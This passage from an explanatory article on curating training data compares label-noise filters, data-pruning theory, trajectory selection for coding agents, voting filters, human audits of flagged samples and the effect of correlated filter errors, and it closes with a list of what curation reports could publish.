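- A label-aware rule also requires the sample's label to match the one the curator would give.

This isn't the division between data-centric and learning-centric curation. A neighbour vote and confident learning both use the label, while duplicate removal ignores it.

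For both kinds of rule, the theory gives an exact formula for the test error when the numbers of samples and weights grow in proportion. For label-agnostic rules, it also gives the best choice when data are plentiful, the share to keep is fixed and the curator's boundary is almost exactly right. That choice is "keep hard" if the labels are also nearly perfect, because samples near the boundary locate it most precisely, and "keep easy" if the labels are imperfect, because the wrong labels are near the boundary.

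Dohmatob and colleagues simulated small and large datasets with perfect and imperfect labels, and compared "keep hard" with random deletion. In three of the four cases, the model did best when trained on the full dataset. Deleting samples gave a better model only when the dataset was large and the labels were perfect.

That result is less discouraging than it looks, because in the simulations with imperfect labels the curator was no more accurate than the labeller. Kröber and colleagues' filters were more accurate than the labeller at noise levels up to 50%, because correct labels still outnumbered each kind of wrong label and the network could learn from them.

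Dohmatob and colleagues found a similar dependence in experiments on ImageNet, where a network labelled the images and chose which to keep. "Keep easy" gave better results when they had first trained that network on 160,000 images, but "keep hard" was better when they had trained it on 1.2 million. When they repeatedly retrained a network on its own labels, using all the images made it worse each time, while using only hard images with valid labels kept its accuracy steady.

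The benefit of a small set can also depend on the test. Dohmatob and colleagues collected published results for one language model on the AIME mathematics competition. The model solved 56.7% of the problems after training on 1,000 selected examples, 53.3% after 59,000 and 50.2% after 114,000. On the hardest questions, it solved 28.4% after 1,000 examples and 64.9% after a million. These results come from separate studies that used different examples, so the amount of data was not the only difference.

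### Filters with and without training in the loop

Training language models to write software raises a similar choice. The training samples are trajectories, which record the steps an agent took to fix a problem in a program. *MetaCurate* (Kim, Oh et al., 2026) compared searching for a good filter with and without training models during the search.

CurateEvo fine-tunes a model on the trajectories that a filter selects, tests the model and revises the filter. MetaCurate instead has a language model choose which of two trajectories would be the better training example, and revises the filter when it ranks the pair differently. The finished filter then scores every trajectory separately. CurateEvo cost 3.5 times as much and tried three filters, while MetaCurate tried 45. CurateEvo is only loosely learning-centric because it evaluates a whole selection by the resulting model rather than each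 sample by its loss.

The researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on 1,000 trajectories chosen in different ways and tested it on 500 software problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved for two pools of trajectories.

| Training data | Pool of 4,286 | Pool of 17,220 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| 1,000 at random | 61.7 | 52.9 |
| 1,000 successful runs | 61.9 | 54.4 |
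| 1,000 by hand-written rules | 63.1 | 54.4 |
| 1,000 by CurateEvo | 62.7 | 53.6 |
| 1,000 by MetaCurate | 64.0 | 56.5 |
| Whole pool | 63.1 | 54.0 |

MetaCurate beat random selection by 2.3 and 3.6 points, or about 12 and 18 problems, while CurateEvo's lead over random selection was only 1.0 and 0.7 points. The standard deviations, which ranged from 0.2 to 2.0 points, come from three tests of the same trained model, so they leave out the variation between training runs. MetaCurate's lead is probably real, but CurateEvo's could easily be chance. In the smaller pool, 1,000 randomly chosen trajectories provided most of the gain from fine-tuning.

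Whether a trajectory solved its problem is also a poor basis for deciding whether to delete it, because a failed attempt can contain a sound diagnosis and a successful one can contain many wasted steps. When only one trajectory in a pair had solved its problem, the judging model preferred the failed one 28.3% of the time.

Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) compared a learning-centric filter with a pretrained one in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*. They trained a CLIP-like model on 11.49 million captioned images from the web. At regular intervals, the model scored how well each caption matched its image, and the top 30% of pairs got double weight. The other pairs stayed in the training set. The pretrained filter scored the pairs with OpenAI's CLIP and did not learn from the data it filtered.

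| Training data | Average score on 38 tasks | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| Only the 30% that OpenAI's CLIP scored highest | 17.3 | 7.3 |
| All pairs, with that 30% at double weight | 19.6 | 9.8 |
| All pairs, with the self-filter's final 30% at double weight | 19.7 | 9.9 |

The two filters worked equally well, but these results don't show that they chose the same pairs. The gains on the 38-task average are smaller than the standard deviations of about one point. The ImageNet gains are clearer because accuracy varied by at most 0.2 points between runs. Giving pairs double weight helped, while deleting pairs hurt. *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* (Zhao et al., 2026) reports a similar result for language models, where reweighting samples during training beat selecting them beforehand for the same amount of computation.

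Deletion did help when training was short. After an eighth as much training, a model trained on only the 30% of pairs chosen by OpenAI's CLIP scored 15.8, against 13.5 for a model trained on everything. With more training, the model trained on everything scored higher, as in Mohri and colleagues' experiments on web text. A short run can't use all the data, so it does better with only good pairs, but a long run eventually needs the variety in the rest.

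Nicolicioiu and colleagues also tried repeatedly filtering the data and retraining from scratch, using each model to choose the next one's training pairs. Four rounds raised the score from 13.5 to 15.6, but a single model trained on all the pairs for the same total time reached 18.4. Their main experiments had no control that removed pairs at random, so it is unclear how much of the loss from deletion came from having fewer pairs and how much from which pairs were removed.

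### Rare classes and hard examples

An average score can fall only slightly even when a filter seriously harms the model's performance on a rare class. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test photographs show shawls and a filter has deleted every shawl from the training set. The model will get all 20 wrong, but its accuracy will fall by at most two points. Kröber and colleagues' image sets had classes of similar size, so their test could not reveal this harm.

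As with the skin lesions, a single threshold for all classes removes many good samples of the rare ones. *CARE* (2026) explains that a network has fewer samples of a rare class to learn from, so it gives that class lower probabilities even when the label is right. Rare classes also tend to have a higher share of wrong labels, so exempting them from filtering would leave much of the noise in the data.

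In an extreme case from *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled sample of two rare classes in medical images with classes of unequal size, and the resulting network got none of their test images right. On tissue images with classes of nearly equal size and half of the labels wrong, Co-teaching raised the best accuracy from 76.6% to 91.9%. A separate threshold for each class, along with two other changes to training, improved results on medical images with real label errors. Docta's quotas work similarly, but they can't protect rare items within a garment type, such as pink suits.

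Human review shows that many of the samples wrongly marked as errors are hard examples. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) ranks handwriting samples by how much a network's reading differs from the given text. Reviewers checked the 50 highest-ranked samples in each part of the data. The ones they cleared were valid but hard to read, and a handwriting recognition system will have to read many more like them.

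Deleting hard examples can still help in some kinds of training. In adversarial training, a network learns from images that a program has altered slightly to fool it, which makes it harder to fool later. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that this raises the difficulty of hard examples much more than that of easy ones, and that the network can fit the hard ones only by memorising their labels. Removing hard examples can make the network more robust, but the best cut-off is difficult to find. The paper therefore keeps them and softens their labels, moving more probability to the other classes for harder examples. This improved robustness without losing what the network could learn from those images.

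## What should be done with samples that only one method flags?

On the clothing photographs, the two filters agreed on deleting 6.21% of the dataset, while another 38.94% had a mark from only one of them. Liu and colleagues deleted all of it because they had photographs to spare. Curators with less data have other choices. Smith and Martinez name filtering, weighting and correcting as ways to treat noisy samples before training. With two filters, a curator can:

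- delete the union, which is every sample that either filter marked
- delete only the overlap
- add a third detector and delete whatever at least two of the three mark (with two filters, a majority vote is the same as the overlap)
- keep everything but give the marked samples less weight in training
- relabel the marked samples automatically
- send the marked samples to people.

### Consensus and majority filters

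*Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 1999) had already shown the trade-off between deleting more samples and deleting fewer by comparing two voting rules. Brodley and Friedl trained a decision tree, a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each sample the label of the most similar training sample. Each classifier made out-of-fold predictions, as in confident learning, and marked the samples whose label differed from its prediction. The majority filter deleted a sample if at least two classifiers marked it, and the consensus filter deleted it only if all three did.

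One of their five datasets held satellite measurements of vegetation at 3,398 places, sorted into 11 types of land cover. They added label errors to the 3,063 training samples, mostly between types that people confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland. The accuracy figures are for a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the samples left after removal.

| Planted errors | Good samples deleted (majority / consensus) | Errors kept (majority / consensus) | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, consensus |
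| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5% | 16% / 6% | 5% / 14% | 84.2% | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| 14.2% | 20% / 7% | 18% / 42% | 76.5% | 85.0% | 82.8% |
| 29.4% | 29% / 10% | 37% / 66% | 67.3% | 75.0% | 72.9% |

With 14.2% of the labels wrong, the majority filter deleted 895 samples, including 357 of the 435 planted errors. The consensus filter deleted 446, including 253 of the errors. The majority filter lost nearly three times as many good samples, but the classifier trained on its output did better because the errors that the consensus filter kept did more harm than the loss of good data. The two classifiers did equally well only at the lowest noise level.

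Brodley and Friedl therefore recommended majority filters when data are plentiful and consensus filters when they are scarce. The evidence for using consensus filters on scarce data is weaker. On their smallest dataset, 690 credit applications, a linear classifier's accuracy differed by at most 3.3 points between the two filters, and the standard deviations across ten runs ranged from about 2 to 7 points.

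Voting also failed to protect rare classes. Another dataset recorded the severity of bush fires on a scale from 1 (no fire) to 8. Before the researchers planted any errors, the majority filter cut the 972 training samples with a fire to 49. The accuracy of a decision tree still rose from 62.0% to 70.6%. After training on the filtered data, the tree predicted "no fire" almost every time, which was correct for about 70% of the test days. The consensus filter also flagged nearly all the fire samples. Verbaeten and Van Assche (2003), who also used consensus and majority votes, note that the outliers such filters remove include "surprising correct data" as well as errors.

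Smith and Martinez note that researchers have generally tested filters with few learning algorithms or few datasets. Later tests have given conflicting results. On the phone apps, deleting only what all three detectors had marked did almost no harm, while deleting everything that any of them had marked did clear harm. For web text, keeping the pages that either of two classifiers accepted worked at least as well as requiring both. The better rule kept more data in these two cases, but less data with the land cover samples. The land cover errors were planted, so they were known to be errors, whereas nobody knows how many of the marked apps had wrong labels.

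### Paying people to check the marked samples

A curator with money for labels can buy more of them for the samples that a filter marks. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared ways to spend a budget of 12,000 labels on four language tasks. In its approach, people label 10,000 samples once each, and a model trained on those labels picks out the 1,000 most suspicious samples. Those samples get two more labels each, and a majority vote of the three decides the final label. The table gives average scores across models of different sizes. The robust method in the table adds a layer to the network that learns how labels get confused with one another.

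| Use of the 12,000 labels | Offensive language | Inference between sentences | Sentiment | Question answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12,000 samples, one label each | 81.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 28.6 |
| 4,000 samples, three labels each | 80.4 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| 12,000 samples, one label each, robust method | 81.8 | 59.2 | 61.1 | – |
| 10,000 samples, the 1,000 with the highest loss relabelled | 81.6 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 29.2 |

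Labelling every sample three times was the worst choice on every task. Relabelling the high-loss samples scored only 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than giving each sample one label, less than the variation between runs on most of the tasks. On all four tasks, choosing the 1,000 samples by loss did better than choosing them at random, so the filter helped. Scores fell when Chen and colleagues dropped the relabelled samples from training instead of using them.

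They also measured how much four detectors overlapped on the sentiment task, and how many of the marked labels were wrong. Loss and area under the margin had a Jaccard index of 0.54 with each other, and precisions of 57% and 60%. A third detector, which marks samples far from the average embedding of their class, had an index of 0.32 with loss and a precision of 47%. Two unrelated detectors that each marked 1,000 of 10,000 samples would have an index of about 0.05.

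The fourth detector ranks samples by the average probability of the given label during training. It flagged none of the samples that the loss flagged, although the two scores measure nearly the same thing, and its precision was 19%. The ranking may have been faulty, but the low precision showed that the detector disagreed with the others because its selections were poor, not because it found different errors. No precision figures are available for the clothing photographs.

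The share of flagged samples that are actually mislabeled also varies greatly between datasets. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) ran confident learning on ten well-known datasets and had five crowd workers check each flagged sample, or a random selection where there were too many. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers accepted it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, but the share was 15% for handwritten digits and 90% for sound clips. Deleting every flagged digit would remove more than five correctly labeled samples for each mislabeled one.

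### An audit of the four groups

Two filters divide a dataset into four groups: samples that both marked, samples that only the first marked, samples that only the second marked, and samples that neither marked. A curator can estimate the error rate in each group in four steps:

1. Draw the same number of samples at random from each group, for example 400.
2. Mix them, and don't tell the reviewers which group a sample came from.
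3. Have people judge each label, with a rule fixed beforehand for unclear cases.
4. Multiply each group's error rate by its share of the dataset, and add the results to get the total noise rate.

With 400 samples, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points when half of the labels are wrong, and about 3 points when 12% are. Equal samples matter because the overlap is so small that a random sample of 1,600 clothing photographs would contain only about 99 that both filters had marked, and the margin for those would be about 10 points. At the prices Liu and colleagues paid, three votes on each of 1,600 photographs would cost $12.

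Only the group sizes below are real. I invented the error rates, choosing them to add up to the 22.2% noise rate of the majority vote.

| Group | Share of the dataset | Invented error rate | Wrong labels, as a share of the dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marked by both filters | 6.21% | 60% | 3.7% |
| Marked by the data-centric filter only | 20.15% | 45% | 9.1% |
| Marked by the learning-centric filter only | 18.79% | 15% | 2.8% |
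| Marked by neither | 54.85% | 12% | 6.6% |
| Total | 100% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

With these rates, each deletion rule would have the following effect. The last row assumes that people check every marked photograph without making mistakes.

| What the curator deletes | Share deleted | Wrong labels among the deleted | Good samples lost, as a share of the dataset | Noise left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
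| Overlap only | 6.2% | 60% | 2.5% | 19.7% |
| Learning-centric removal set | 25.0% | 26% | 18.5% | 20.9% |
| Data-centric removal set | 26.4% | 49% | 13.6% | 12.8% |
| Union | 45.2% | 35% | 29.5% | 12.0% |
| Only the marked samples that people confirm as wrong | 15.6% | 100% | 0% | 7.8% |

Here the curator should use the data-centric filter alone. Deleting every sample that either method flags would remove another 18.79% of the dataset and lower the noise by only 0.8 points. About 164,000 of the roughly 193,000 extra photographs removed would have correct labels. Deleting only the samples that both methods flag would be cautious, but it would leave most of the noise.

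Different error rates would justify a different choice. Suppose the error rate is 35% in each of the two groups that only one filter flagged, and 9% in the group that neither flagged. The total noise is still about 22%, and the overlap is the same. Removing only the samples the data-centric filter flagged would leave 15.6% noise, while removing the union of both filters' flagged samples would leave 9%, so a curator with plenty of data might well remove the union. The curator can't tell the two cases apart from the published overlap but can with an audit. In general, deleting a group lowers the noise rate only if its error rate is higher than the average error rate of the samples it is removed from.

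The audit can also supply weights. If each sample is weighted by the chance that its label is right, the weights in the first example are 0.40, 0.55, 0.85 and 0.88. Wrong labels then make up 18.8% of the total weight instead of 22.2%. The gain is small, but no sample is lost. Training with a noise-robust method also avoids deletion, and it needs no marks. Liu and colleagues tested 11 robust methods on a subset of 50,000 clothing photographs, and all of them beat ordinary training, by 1.3 to 5.1 points. They didn't compare these gains with deletion on the same photographs.

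Relabelling needs the most caution, since a wrong new label can be worse than a missing sample. Brodley and Friedl suggested, but had not yet tested, relabelling a sample if all the classifiers predict the same other class and discarding it if they disagree about its class.

Sending flagged samples to human reviewers looks best in the table. Checking all of the roughly 463,000 flagged photographs with three votes each would cost about $3,500 at the rates Liu and colleagues paid. However, they estimate that their workers earned only $2.50 to $3 an hour, while Northcutt and colleagues paid $7.20. Real reviewers also make mistakes, so the remaining noise would be higher than 7.8%.

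### Errors that neither filter marks

In the first example, the photographs that neither filter marked have a 12% error rate, so no deletion rule based on the two filters could bring the noise below that. Curators tend to skip unmarked samples because they run filters to avoid checking everything. A check on ImageNet shows how misleading skipping them can be.

Confident learning marked 5,440 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, and crowd workers agreed that 2,916 of those had wrong labels. If every unmarked label is right, the noise rate is about 6%. Northcutt and colleagues then reviewed images themselves, with help from an experienced data labeller. They took one marked image at random from each of the 934 classes that had any, and one unmarked image from each of the 1,000 classes. The reviewers didn't know which images were marked. They saw the given label and the network's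 best alternative in random order, and chose one, both or neither. At least two people judged each image, and they discussed the 23% on which they disagreed.

| Verdict | Marked images | Unmarked images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Given label is right | 58.7% | 84.0% |
| The alternative is right | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Both labels apply | 13.1% | 9.1% |
| Neither applies | 10.6% | 3.7% |

Marked images were 2.6 times as likely to have a label problem, 41.4% against 16.0%, so the marks were useful. But 89% of the images were unmarked, so the label problems among them amounted to about 14% of the dataset. Adding the 6% that crowd workers had confirmed gives a noise rate near 20%. About seven in ten of the errors were among images that the filter had passed.

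More than half of the problems among the unmarked images were pictures to which both labels applied, for example because they showed two objects. A strict curator may not count these as errors. Without them, the error rates are 28% for marked images and 7% for unmarked ones, which makes the mark a better guide to errors than before. Even so, about two-thirds of the errors would be in the unmarked group, because it is eight times as large.

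The expert review took an average of 67 seconds per image, compared with five for the crowd workers. At that pace, auditing 1,600 photographs would take about 30 hours. The crowd workers reached similar totals on the same marked images, but they tended to accept the network's suggestion when the experts thought neither label was right. Crowd workers are probably good enough for a quick audit of clothing types, but expert review is worth the extra hours for fabrics or skin diseases.

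### Why the overlap cannot count errors

It is tempting to estimate the errors that both filters missed from the overlap. Ecologists do something similar with fish. They catch and mark 100 fish, release them, and later catch another 100. If 20 of the second catch have marks, the first catch presumably included a fifth of the lake, which must therefore hold about 500 fish. In general, with catches of $n_1$ and $n_2$ and $m$ animals in both, the estimate is

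$$\hat{N}=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

This is called capture-recapture. For the clothing filters, it gives

$$\frac{26.36\times 25}{6.21}\approx 106$$

so 106% of the dataset would be mislabelled, which is impossible.

The formula makes several assumptions, and most of them fail for filters:

- Everything caught must be a fish. The filters also catch good samples, at least half of the union by the majority vote.
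- The second catch must not depend on the first. Filters that both look for unusual photographs, or that specialise in different errors, break this condition.
- Every fish must be equally easy to catch. A single cardigan among sweaters is easy to find, while a thousand cardigans from one bad search are nearly invisible to both filters.
- The population must not change between catches. This one holds, since both filters ran on the same photographs.

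The first failure explains the 106%. If two filters mark fractions $n_1$ and $n_2$ of the data at random, they share $n_1n_2$ of it, and the formula gives exactly 100% whatever the noise rate. The 106% therefore adds nothing to the earlier finding that the overlap was slightly below chance. On the phone apps, where the overlap was 1.83 times the chance level, the same calculation gives 55%, which is no better supported even though it looks more believable.

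An audit removes the false catches. In the first invented example, the data-centric filter caught wrong labels amounting to 12.8% of the dataset, the learning-centric filter 6.5%, and both 3.7%. From the unrounded figures, the formula estimates that 22.5% of the labels are wrong. This is close to the true 22.2% because I happened to choose rates at which the two filters catch errors almost independently. In the second example, the formula gives 29.8% when the true share is 22.3%, because the filters found different errors more often than independent filters would, which makes the overlap small and the estimate too high. If both filters miss the same difficult errors, the estimate is too low. A curator who has already drawn the audit sample should check the unmarked group as well.

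Statisticians have developed more careful ways to estimate error rates from how often classifiers agree. According to Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, these methods typically assume that the classifiers' errors are independent given the true label, and become unreliable when the classifiers make the same mistakes.

### When filters share mistakes

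Agreement between two filters is good evidence that a sample is noisy only if the filters seldom make the same mistake. Brodley and Friedl analyzed voting in the ideal case, where the filters' mistakes are independent. If three such filters each delete a share $e$ of the good samples, the majority filter deletes $3e^2(1-e)+e^3$ of the good samples and the consensus filter only $e^3$.

On the land cover data with 14.2% planted errors, the nearest-neighbour filter alone deleted 24% of the good samples and kept 24% of the errors. If the other two filters were about as accurate and made unrelated mistakes, voting should have done much better than it did:

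| | One filter | Majority, expected | Majority, observed | Consensus, expected | Consensus, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good samples deleted | 24% | 15% | 20% | 1% | 7% |
| Errors kept | 24% | 15% | 18% | 56% | 42% |

The consensus filter deleted about five times as many good samples as it would have if the three classifiers' mistakes had been independent. All three used the same 13 measurements and learned from the same faulty labels, so they could easily all misclassify a place with unusual vegetation.

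Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for such shared mistakes. If two judges wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the share that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The same arithmetic works for filters that wrongly mark good samples. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, and each filter catches 60% of the errors and marks 15% of the good samples. Half of the samples each filter marks are then mislabelled. If the filters' mistakes are unrelated, both mark 2.25% of the good samples, and 80% of the samples in the overlap are mislabelled. If their mistakes on good samples have a correlation of 0.3, both mark 6.1% of the good samples. Only 60% of the overlap is then mislabelled, so the second filter adds much less evidence than it would if the mistakes were unrelated.

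Choosing filters that look different may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested the common assumption that pairing language models from different families prevents shared mistakes. Their models judged whether claims were true, which is a different task from finding label errors. With one way of reading the models' internal activations, pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual judges mattered at least as much as their variety.

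Stronger networks can also be worse at contradicting common label errors. Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 networks on 1,428 ImageNet images with corrected labels that people had agreed on. NASNet-Large ranked first on the original, wrong labels but 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 ranked last on the wrong labels and first on the corrected ones. The larger network had presumably learned the labellers' habits. A ResNet-50 helped choose the images and propose the corrections, which probably favours similar networks a little. Even so, a curator can't fix shared mistakes just by adding a second powerful network trained on the same labels.

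Docta and EarlyStopCE flagged the same samples too rarely for shared mistakes to be the main problem in the overlap. Label errors among the samples that neither flagged are a bigger concern. The two methods may miss the same errors because both assess a photograph by the labels of similar ones, either directly or through a network, and both start from a pretrained network that may represent fabric badly.

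### What a curation report should publish

A few more columns and one small table would let readers judge a filtered dataset for themselves. A curation report should include:

- The full table of what each filter marked, for the whole dataset and for each class. The union and the overlap alone don't show whether one class lost most of its samples.
- The marked samples themselves, with a column for each filter, so that other people can apply a different rule.
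- The exact settings. For a data-centric filter, these include the encoder and the number of neighbours. For a learning-centric one, they include the number of epochs, the random seed, the threshold and which probability the filter recorded.
- The overlap between two runs of the same filter with different seeds. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement between two methods is random.
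- The error rate in each of the four groups, with the sample sizes and margins of error, the question that reviewers answered and the rule for unclear cases.
- The accuracy of a model trained on each version of the data (uncleaned, cleaned by each filter, and cleaned by the union), with a version that lost the same number of samples at random. The report should give the results for each class, on test labels that people have checked.
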